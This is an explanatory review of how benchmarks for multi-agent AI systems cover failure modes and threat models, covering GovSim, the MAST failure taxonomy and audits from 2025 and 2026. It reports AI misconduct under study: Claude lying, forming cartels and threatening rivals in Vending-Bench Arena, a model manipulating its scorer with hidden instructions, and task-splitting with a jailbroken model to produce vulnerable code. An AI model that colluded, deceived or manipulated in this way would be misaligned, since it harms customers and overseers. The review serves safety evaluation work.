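# Coverage of failure modes and threat models in benchmarks for multi-agent AI systems

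## What does it mean for a multi-agent test to cover a risk?

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of AI agents that work together, compete or share an environment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company in which one agent processes a new employee, others open the computer accounts and others set up the payroll. Agents with different owners may also bid against each other or draw on the same resource. Such groups can fail even when every agent works well alone, and researchers have built tests to find out how. Whether a test covers a risk involves several questions: whether that kind of failure can occur in the test and would show in the score, whether the test represents a route to serious harm, and how closely its setting resembles real use.

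### Agents, systems and tests

An agent is a language model running inside a program, usually called scaffolding, that lets it observe and act on an environment. The scaffolding gives the model observations, such as a web page's text or a command's output, and turns the model's replies into actions. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the model calls in advance.

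Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the output of one can affect another. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) limit the term to "separately addressable" participants, which can influence each other through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. The agents can all run on the same model, provided that each has its own identity and message history.

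This definition excludes much that looks like teamwork. Asking a model the same question a hundred times and keeping the most common answer is repeated sampling, because the outputs don't come from separate participants. A single agent that drafts a plan, criticises it and checks the result is also excluded, as long as all the steps stay inside that agent. If the critic has its own identity and memory, and other participants can write to it, the system becomes multi-agent. The difference is small in practice, and two people counting multi-agent tests may well disagree about which ones qualify.

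A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which two or more distinct agents interact with each other or with a shared environment. It can be a benchmark or a single experiment. Multi-agent evaluations are needed because agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group, as Reid and colleagues point out.

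### Three ways to fail

A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, described separately from the harm that follows. Reid and colleagues use "risk" to also cover how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences are. A test that produces a failure therefore shows how the system can go wrong, but assessing the risk still requires evidence from elsewhere.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains the most widely used list of multi-agent failure modes. It sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives align.

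*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate effectively. For example, traffic is safe if all drivers keep left or all keep right, but not if some do each. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They then put the two in the same traffic scenes. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters planted the clash of conventions, the result shows that the failure can happen but gives little indication of how often it would.

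*Conflict* is harm that arises because agents' objectives partly clash, which gives them reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another (an outcome off the Pareto frontier, in economic terms). They exclude cases in which the objectives are completely opposed, because one agent can then gain only at another's expense. Conflict can occur without hostility. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every diner's assistant did the same, the restaurants would be half empty despite being fully booked.

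*Collusion* means that agents cooperate where cooperation is unwanted, as when petrol stations keep their prices high together. Hammond and colleagues cite investigations of the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017 and margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents. Collusion can occur without anyone intending it, since a pricing system can learn that it is profitable.

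Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about other agents, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse because they stem from the agents' goals. Two-year-old test scores may therefore overstate current miscoordination and understate current conflict.

The report also names seven risk factors that can cause these failure modes: information asymmetries, network effects (a small change in one part of a network alters the behaviour of the whole), selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Some failures fit the factors better than the modes. For example, an error that passes from agent to agent may have nothing to do with anyone's objectives.

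Some other researchers have adopted the scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, uses the three modes and the factors almost unchanged. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) instead groups collusion, cascading failures, information leaks between agents, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures into a single category of multi-agent risk. Audits that count coverage can disagree simply because they categorise risks differently.

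### Two meanings of "threat model"

In AI developers' safety policies, a threat model describes how an AI capability or behaviour could lead to serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has three "tracked categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision and, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

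The EU still treats persuasion as a risk to assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the providers concerned must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Together, the two documents give reasonable headings for an audit: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, persuasion, autonomy, and the automation of AI research and development. These categories matter in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model.

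In computer security, a "threat model" describes an adversary, so "attacker model" is a clearer name for it. Yang and colleagues require such a model to state the attacker's position, what the attacker can do, how long the influence persists, and which party and property the defence protects. For example, the attacker might write a web page that an agent reads, or control one of the agents outright.

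"Threat model" can mean a description of the attacker or a causal pathway to serious harm, and a test can have one without the other. Suppose a malicious web page makes one agent pass a false instruction to other agents, and the worst result is a wrong hotel booking. This test has a complete attacker model but no apparent route to serious harm. A test of whether five agents could plan a cyberattack together would have such a route and need no attacker inside the group. Hammond and colleagues use the term in both senses within two pages, for the malicious human user whom testers usually imagine and for the causal pathways on which multi-agent evaluations should be based. They add that researchers are still working out those pathways, which is one reason to expect gaps in coverage.

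### What agents can do and what they tend to do

A capability test measures whether agents can do something when asked or encouraged to, while a propensity test measures whether they do it without being asked. CSET notes that the EU code treats capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. A high score on one does not necessarily mean a high score on the other.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment of each kind. In the capability experiment, Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks into parts, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with strict safeguards and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weak model with few safeguards. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination of Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 succeeded 43% of the time. The method assumes that an adversary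 divides the task, so the 43% figure measures what the combination makes possible. It isn't evidence that two models would arrange this themselves.

For the propensity experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models with hidden instructions, then told it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when told that the scorer was human. This is a propensity test because nobody asked the model to attack, but the documents supplied the method and the task called for a high score, so 4% is the rate for a model prepared in this way.

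### The parts of realism

Realism is how closely a test matches real use, and a test can be realistic in some respects but not others. The *task* may be work that people give to agents, or a game. The *tools* may be ordinary software with ordinary permissions, or a box where the agent enters a number. The *stakes* are realistic if success and failure bring rewards and penalties similar to those outside the test. *Participants* covers how many agents take part, whether they run on different models, and whether people are present. *Duration* matters because some failures take time to build up, and a test that stops after ten steps cannot catch a mistake that causes damage at step five hundred.

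### A worked example: GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on this work by studying self-government in a GovSim commons.

Five agents fish in one lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program removes the fish, announces how much each agent took and opens a group discussion. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is dead. A full run lasts twelve months. Two other scenarios, sheep on a common pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

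The most that the group can take without shrinking next month's stock is

f(t) = max { x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) },

where h(t) is the stock in month t and g is the growth factor. With g = 2 this comes to half the stock, so five agents at a full lake can take 10 tons each for ever. The main score is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3%, or 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 40%. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never lasted the full year, and several used up the entire resource in the first month. These models are from 2024, and their results should not be applied to current models.

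The failure mode in this fishing scenario is conflict, because each agent earns money for its own catch but all of them lose if the fish run out. Hammond and colleagues also classify it as conflict, with selection pressures and problems of commitment and trust as the risk factors. The scenario does not test for collusion, since everyone wants the agents to agree to limit their catch, whereas the same agreement among rival producers could be a cartel.

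| Test | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Persuasion | Autonomy | AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

A table of benchmarks against risks, like this one, is called a coverage matrix. Among the threat models, only the blank for persuasion is debatable, since the rules explicitly allow agents to persuade one another and over half of their utterances are negotiation. It is left blank because the score measures fish, not persuasion, and there is no human to manipulate.

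The one filled cell records that conflict can occur in GovSim, but a low score does not establish that clashing motives were the cause. A purely selfish agent that planned ahead would also spare the lake, so a collapse may come from poor forecasting as easily as from greed. Piatti and colleagues favour poor forecasting as the explanation for most models. They found that a model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. Average survival also rose by four months when they added a sentence to the agents' memory that began from the thought "what if everybody does that?" However, that sentence contained the value of f(t), so it spared the agents the arithmetic as well as prompting a moral consideration.

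The standard version is closer to a propensity test than to a pure capability test, because Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards either cooperation or greed. It also has no attacker. In one variant, a newcomer joins after three months, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and GPT-4o's survival rate falls from 53.3% to 33.3%. The newcomer is selfish rather than hostile, and the experiment doesn't specify a security property for the other agents to defend.

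GovSim scores low on nearly every aspect of realism. Agents only have to name one number a month, they have no outside tools, and the money is imaginary. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the participants are five instances of the same model, so no people take part. GovSim does better on duration, because twelve rounds are enough for a norm to form and break. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real shared resources have far more complicated dynamics, but defend the simple rules as easier to interpret. They regard the free discussion between agents as a step towards realism compared with the bare games of behavioural economics.

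## Which failure modes and threat models do existing benchmarks cover?

Since 2025, three audits have sorted multi-agent tests by risk, much as the matrix above did for GovSim. Many tests of miscoordination existed by spring 2025, and over the following year researchers built a series of tests of collusion and of attacks on groups of agents. Very few tests connect a group of agents to weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The counts behind these statements are less reliable than they look, because the audits searched for different things and used different rules for deciding when a test covers a risk.

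### How the audits found their tests

The earliest audit is a survey of 32 papers on multi-agent evaluation, which a student wrote for a college class. The student searched Google Scholar for "multi-agent" together with words for evaluation and for language models, saved the first 500 results, and had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, screen them by title and abstract. o1 kept 85 papers, and the student read these and kept 29. The student then added two more from reference lists and one that colleagues in AI safety suggested. One person did all the coding. The survey gives no end date for the search, but it was probably spring 2025, because the survey includes Vending-Bench, a test from February 2025 in which agents run a vending machine business, and its latest dated reference is from 29 April 2025.

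The student checked o1's screening of the first 30 results by hand and found that it had missed nothing relevant. Google Scholar ranked these results highest, so the check is weak evidence about the other 470. The search terms and the question put to o1 also both specified benchmarks or evaluation frameworks, so they could easily have excluded one-off experiments, such as the one in which Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks between a strong and a weak model.

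*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, by Li, Fung and colleagues, reviews benchmarks for agent safety in general. Between January and March 2026, they searched scholarly databases and conference proceedings and followed citations from well-known papers. They included a benchmark if it tested agents that use tools, run code or interact with an environment, if it explicitly measured safety, security or alignment, and if other researchers could reproduce it. They excluded benchmarks that measure only how well agents perform. The final set has 40 benchmarks, most of them for single agents, plus five related resources that they kept out of the main counts.

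Yang and colleagues collected 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and identified 44 whose main contribution is a security evaluation. Their audit is the most recent of the audits and includes at least one work from June 2026. Forty-two of the 44 evaluate an attack or a failure, and 16 of those also evaluate a defence. The other two, CalBench and MAGPIE, test whether agents keep information private when there is no explicit attacker.

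GovSim shows how much these rules matter. The 2025 survey includes it as a test of conflict, but both later audits omit it, presumably because a fishing game is neither a safety benchmark by Li and colleagues' definition nor a security evaluation by Yang and colleagues' definition. More games like it would not change either audit's count.

### Failure modes

In the 2025 survey, 26 of the 32 papers tested miscoordination, about half tested conflict and five tested collusion. The numbers overlap because a paper can count in more than one category. In an extreme case, the survey counts AvalonBench as a test of miscoordination, conflict, collusion and persuasion. AvalonBench uses Avalon, a party game in which players on secret teams try to work out who is on which side.

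Most of the conflict tests were economic games or party games, and all five collusion papers used party games. Two used Avalon, one used the similar game Werewolf, and two used team word-guessing games. The rules require players to keep secrets and mislead each other, so a high score is some evidence that agents could collude but very weak evidence that they would do so without being asked. The survey makes this point and recommends collusion tests set in realistic work, such as one in which two research agents secretly try to misreport the result of a safety experiment.

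The finding about party games was out of date within a year. Nine of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' audit have multi-agent risk as a main target, and eight of those appeared after April 2025.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ColludeBench | Collusion through hidden messages, in markets, auctions and peer review | 600 runs |
| Colosseum | Collusion within a cooperating group that allocates resources or schedules meetings | 3 environments, 6 models |
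| MultiAgentFraudBench | Collusion in financial fraud on social platforms | 2,800 posts, 16 models |
| AgentLeak | Leaks of private information through messages, shared memory and tools | 1,000 scenarios |
| MAGPIE | Leaks of private information during collaboration | 200 tasks |
| PsySafe | Spread of dangerous behaviour from one agent to the group | 859 tasks |
| BAD-ACTS | An agent inside the group that manipulates the others | 188 harmful actions |
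| SafeAgents | Weaknesses that come from how the group is organised | 4 existing benchmarks, 5 designs |
| TAMAS | Six types of attack, including colluding agents and impersonation | 300 attack cases |

Three of the nine benchmarks test for collusion, and none of these is a party game. Researchers have therefore partly followed the advice to build more collusion tests, although the newer tests still use simulated markets and workplaces.

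Coverage of miscoordination appears to have fallen between the two audits. Li and colleagues include coordination failures in their definition of multi-agent risk, but none of the nine benchmarks focuses mainly on agents with a shared goal getting in each other's way. This is probably because this audit excluded tests that measure only performance, and when a team of agents fails to produce a working program, researchers usually record it as poor performance. The two audits therefore don't show that people stopped testing coordination between 2025 and 2026.

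Li and colleagues also report that no benchmark tests cascading failures between agents, or coordination problems that develop over a long time, in production deployments. PsySafe does test a kind of cascade, but in a test environment. It gives dark personality traits to one or more agents and measures whether dangerous conduct spreads to the rest. NetSafe, one of the 44 works in Yang and colleagues' audit, examines how the pattern of connections between agents affects how far an attack reaches. Ordinary mistakes have received even less attention than attacks. Li and colleagues found no benchmark designed mainly to test how one error grows over the steps of a plan, even for a single agent.

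Yang and colleagues classify outcomes by the security property that fails rather than by the three failure modes. These properties include the integrity of a group decision, the independence of agents that are supposed to check each other, and the confidentiality of information that one agent holds. The most common outcome in their 44 works is a corrupted group decision, and the most common attacker controls one or more members of the group. Some of these outcomes fit the older scheme. For example, secret coordination between agents that should be independent is collusion. A false message that travels through honest agents to a powerful tool is harder to classify, since the honest agents may all share the same objective and cooperate well.

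Ten of the 44 works in the audit use deception games or negotiation. In 42 of the 44, the group's membership is fixed before the run begins. The other two let agents create more agents, within limits and under a single administrator. Real groups may include agents from several owners that join and leave during the work. Existing tests therefore provide little evidence about how a newcomer gains trust, how that trust changes, or what happens to its access when it leaves.

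### Threat models

The 2025 survey used a grid to compare failure modes with threat models taken from AI developers' safety policies. Most of the grid was empty. Three papers tested persuasion, one tested autonomy and one tested AI research and development. No paper covered chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Even the filled cells reflect generous counting by the survey. Papers about party games often claim to measure deception, and the survey counted these as persuasion. But the safety policies are concerned with things like political influence over a whole country, which is very different from persuading a few players to vote wrongly. The autonomy entry is Vending-Bench, which the survey included because running a business for a long time draws on skills that an agent would need to acquire resources by itself, although no step in the game leads to serious harm. The survey also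 lists the test under miscoordination because the agents share a goal.

Neither of the 2026 audits repeated this comparison. Li and colleagues treat multi-agent risk and autonomy as separate categories out of ten, with nine benchmarks for multi-agent risk and six for autonomy. The autonomy benchmarks include RepliBench, with 86 tasks on whether agents can copy themselves to other computers, and PropensityBench, with 5,874 scenarios on cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. No benchmark has both multi-agent risk and autonomy as main targets. The only second target among the nine multi-agent benchmarks is privacy, in AgentLeak and MAGPIE. The totals make each category look well covered but don't show this lack of overlap.

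SafeAgents is a partial exception. It runs existing safety benchmarks on groups of agents organised in different ways. One of these benchmarks is AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests on subjects including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation. An auditor could reasonably use this to fill the cell for multi-agent cyberattack, but AgentHarm's tools are synthetic and its tasks need only two to eight of them, so the tasks fall well short of a real intrusion.

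Audits miss some gaps because they have no category for them. Li and colleagues' ten categories don't include the automation of AI research. Their autonomy category comes closest, since it includes SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can pursue a hidden harmful objective while appearing to do an innocent job. Yang and colleagues' scheme describes how security fails, so it has no category for any of the routes to serious harm in developers' policies. The only direct count for the combination of multi-agent failure and threat model is more than a year old and comes from one coder, so it is best treated as a description of spring 2025.

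Relevant measurements can exist even where a cell is empty, because some routes to harm require a skill that researchers can test in one agent. For example, the 2025 survey lists Subversion Strategy Eval, which tests skills needed to sabotage large AI research projects, as relevant to collusion, but leaves it out of the 32 because it has no distinct agents that interact. If models do badly on a skill that every version of a collusion scenario requires, there is good reason to worry less about that scenario. This argument fails when the skill can be split between models, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where testing each model separately would have missed what the pair could do.

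### What a filled cell means

Li and colleagues grade a benchmark's coverage of a risk as *primary* if the risk is an explicit objective of the evaluation, and *secondary* if some test cases touch the risk without that being the stated focus. Including secondary coverage can change the result completely. Their audit found no benchmark with primary coverage of robustness, which includes inconsistent behaviour and actions based on invented information, but seven with secondary coverage. If both grades count, robustness is about as well covered as memory risks, which have seven benchmarks with primary coverage.

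The first author filled in the matrix after reading the papers, and no second person coded it independently. Three language models then reviewed its 450 cells. At least two of them agreed on a correction in four cells, and none suggested a change in the remaining 99.1%. Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of reliability, since the models could see the existing answers and may have been inclined to accept them.

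Their main conclusion is that the counts overstate how deeply the benchmarks test. Their summary rates coverage of multi-agent risk as "high", but the nine benchmarks behind that rating are very similar. All nine put agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give them only a fixed set of tools. None uses a container with real software or a live system. Six measure safety without measuring whether the agents do anything useful, so a group that refused every task would get a perfect score. Only two of the nine had been peer reviewed by early 2026. That number has since risen slightly, as Yang and colleagues' bibliography lists AgentLeak in a journal and the fraud benchmark at a major conference.

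Yang and colleagues' audit shows that many evaluations can cover an attack path without providing much direct evidence about it. One of their eight attack paths is steering, in which other agents or a shared memory pull an agent away from its authorised goal. Their detailed coding assigns this path to about 40 of the 44 evaluations, more than any other path. Yet they describe the direct evidence for steering as limited. Many studies show that agents change their answers or do worse after hearing from others, but few show a lasting change of goal that crosses a stated security boundary. The two findings are compatible because the coding records only whether a test includes the path, not what researchers have established about it.

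A small invented example shows how much a "yes" can hide. Suppose that two benchmarks test collusion. Benchmark A has five short scenarios, runs each one once and records only the final outcome. Benchmark B has 500 runs and keeps a full trace of each one, with every message and action. If agents collude in a share *p* of runs, the chance that collusion occurs at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

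| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry under "collusion" | yes | yes |
| Runs | 5 | 500 |
| What it records | final outcome | full trace |
| Chance that a failure with a true rate of 1% occurs at least once | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| Highest true rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) | 45% | 0.6% |

The two benchmarks have identical rows in an ordinary coverage matrix. But agents that collude almost half the time could still get a clean result on A, while a clean result on B rules out a collusion rate much above one in two hundred. Traces also help readers tell whether an unusually high price at the end of a run came from an agreement between sellers or from each seller's separate miscalculation, which they can't tell from the price alone.

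The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that whoever reads the traces recognises collusion when it occurs. It also overstates B's coverage if all 500 runs repeat the same auction, because they would then provide strong evidence about that auction and almost none about collusion elsewhere. A's five scenarios might at least be five different situations. A more useful matrix would replace "yes" with the number of distinct scenarios, the number of runs of each and the kind of record the benchmark keeps.

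Existing benchmarks differ in how much data they use and how much of each run they observe. GovSim's main results rest on 15 runs per model, while AgentLeak has 4,979 traces from five models. Of the 44 works Yang and colleagues examine, 20 observe the full trace, 20 observe the messages or actions of individual agents, and four observe only the outcome of an episode or the final output. Only 18 of the 44 report exactly how many agents took part.

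### Why the totals cannot be added

The 32 papers, nine benchmarks and 44 evaluations don't add up to 85 separate multi-agent tests, because the lists overlap. AgentLeak, BAD-ACTS, Colosseum, MAGPIE, SafeAgents and TAMAS are in both of the 2026 audits, so the sum counts at least six tests twice. Even with the duplicates removed, the total would have no clear meaning.

| | 2025 survey | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
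|---|---|---|---|
| Period | to about spring 2025 | to March 2026 | to at least June 2026 |
| Unit | papers with a multi-agent evaluation | benchmarks of agent safety | works mainly about evaluating multi-agent security |
| Multi-agent tests | 32 | 9 of 40 | 44 |
| A test covers a risk if | one of its environments represents the risk | the risk is an explicit objective (primary coverage) | the coders assign the risk or attack path to the work |

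The units differ because a paper can contain several tests. One of the word-game papers in the 2025 survey includes more than one game, and the survey counts a risk as present if any of a paper's environments represents it. SafeAgents is a single entry that borrows its tasks from four other benchmarks, two of which, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, have their own entries in Li and colleagues' audit.

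The percentages are also hard to compare because they have different denominators. The 2025 survey found miscoordination in 81% of its multi-agent papers, while 22.5% of Li and colleagues' safety benchmarks, which cover agents of every kind, are about multi-agent risk. Most of the nine benchmarks did not exist at the time of the 2025 search, so a difference between the two audits may reflect new work, a different inclusion rule or both. To separate these explanations, someone would have to pool the lists, remove the duplicates and recode every test under one rule, preferably with two people coding independently.

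### What developers test before release

The audits cover published research. AI developers also test their own models and report the results in system cards, documents that accompany a model's release. These tests bear more directly on deployment decisions, but very few involve more than one agent.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is a short assessment published on 26 August 2026 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 24 July 2026). The assessment doesn't cover models released after it was published.

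The word "only" was slightly too strong even then. Anthropic had included a section called "Multi-agent search" among the capability tests in an earlier card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, it also reported a multi-agent score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic later corrected that score from 86.81% to 86.57%, after finding 11 cases in which the system reached the answer in an unintended way. With the leaks blocked, eight of the 11 answers were still correct.

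These search tests do little to weaken Anderson's broader complaint that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. They measure how well a group finds information when its agents share a goal, so a low score would at most be a sign of miscoordination. The tests give agents no rival interests, no reason to collude and no way to cause serious harm.

Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run rival businesses, is more informative. It tests conflict, and the rivals can also collude against their customers. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in it. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. When the company left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8,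 the behaviour disappeared. The benchmark thus exposed misconduct that a single agent with no competitors would have had little occasion for, and it helped the developer find a cause. However, it simulates only one market, and a model that behaves well there may behave differently when it shares a codebase with other agents.

Developers also run multi-agent experiments outside system cards. Anderson describes one in which Anthropic had agents look for software vulnerabilities, either as a coordinated group or independently, each in its own section of the code. For the same number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the group found about as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents. The experiment belongs in the cell for multi-agent cyberattack, which was blank in 2025. Anderson doubts that the result is strong evidence about real attacks. Separate agents can each find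 a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker may need to combine several flaws, and a large group can also take more actions before the defenders respond. A test that only counts vulnerabilities would not measure either advantage.

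## How do benchmarks measure coordination failures in engineering teams?

Much of the detailed evidence on coordination between agents comes from software engineering tests, which safety audits tend to omit. These tests are informative because a program either passes or fails its checks, and the agents' messages often show where the work went wrong.

### A taxonomy built from traces

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 failure modes that recur in teams of agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived the list from traces rather than from an existing theory of how teams fail. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks, which are programs for running teams of agents. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Following a social science method called grounded theory, the experts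 noted every failure they saw, compared their notes across frameworks and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the list in the same way. In each of three rounds they labelled the same five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement ended at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

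κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, too many to read by hand, so o1 labelled them using the definitions and some human-labelled examples. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 74%, which is high because most failures are absent from most traces, so two labellers would usually both answer "no". o1 missed 23% of the failures that the humans marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were not in the human labels. These error rates are uncertain because the human-labelled set that Cemri and colleagues released has only 21 traces.

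| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
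| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These figures come from the October 2025 revision. Other papers still cite an earlier version. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups, from just over 200 traces.

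The shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. Repeated steps make up 15.7% of the labels, but they occurred in 327 of 400 runs (82%) with two open-source models. Failure counts also depend on the model. CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, averaged almost seven failure labels per run, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 2.5. None of the percentages is a good estimate for current models.

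The "inter-agent misalignment" category also includes failures that don't require a second agent. An agent can act against its own reasoning, drift from the task or restart a conversation, and these three modes account for about 70% of the category. The modes that clearly require a second agent, such as ignoring its input or withholding information from it, are rare.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from the way people organise the agents, so better models alone won't remove them. They tested this on ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. In some of its traces, the agent playing chief product officer ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. When the researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the superior could end a discussion, success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A separate change, which kept the work going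 until the chief technology officer approved it, raised success to 40.6%. The underlying model stayed the same, which supports the argument, but the gains were just three and five extra programs.

### Reading one trace

A trace from HyperAgent, a software repair framework, shows what the labels mean. The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. HyperAgent has a Planner that assigns the work, a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs it.

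The Navigator found the code for the two controls, a slider and a button. In its reasoning, it also worked out a possible fix, redrawing the chart whenever the slider moved, but its message to the Planner contained only the code. Later the Executor returned some output and stated that it was just an example. The Planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as though the test had passed.

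Cemri and colleagues label this trace as disobeying the role specification, because the Navigator went beyond searching, and as withholding information, because it did not share the possible fix. Nothing in the published excerpt points to a motive, though the word "withholding" could suggest one. The Planner's mistake at the end also looks like a verification failure, but the published example doesn't list it as one. Even with good average agreement, the labels depend on which part of a long trace a reader treats as the failure.

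### Agents that share no workspace

In the frameworks behind MAST, agents share a goal and usually an owner and a workspace. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations, called principals. Each agent ran in its own container (an isolated computing environment) with private documents, passwords and instructions. Agents could find each other in a directory and exchange messages, but could not open each other's files.

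Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, nearly half of them legal work. The others included customer service, software releases, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. For each run, the researchers compared the agents' claims with a log of what happened in the containers, checked the finished work and separately judged how each agent treated its principal. From this they derived 20 failure modes, seven of which have no counterpart in MAST.

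| New failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts a colleague only if the task states what that colleague holds |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent concludes that it lacks an ability it has |
| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable although a colleague it never contacted holds it |
| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two parties file records that disagree where they must match |
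| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a recorded action back to the instruction that authorised it |
| Collusion against the mechanism | Agents coordinate to defeat rules on which a principal relies |
| Temporal-validity failure | An agent acts on an approval outside the period in which it is valid |

In one legal scenario, the lead agent stated that an expert's report had not been provided. A technical specialist in the directory had it, but the lead had contacted none of its three colleagues. The lead's memorandum still scored 0.75 out of 1. In a shared workspace the lead could have opened the file itself, so this failure could hardly have appeared in the traces used to develop MAST.

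Of the other 13 modes, Shekkizhar and colleagues classify five as the same as a MAST mode and six as more acute versions of one. The last two change meaning when the agents have different principals. For example, MAST treats withholding information as a failure, but a negotiator should conceal its client's lowest acceptable price, and revealing it would be the failure. In a dispute over a service contract, two agents agreed on $24,000 in credits and passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the vendor's agent revealed confidential findings about the cause of an incident and scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

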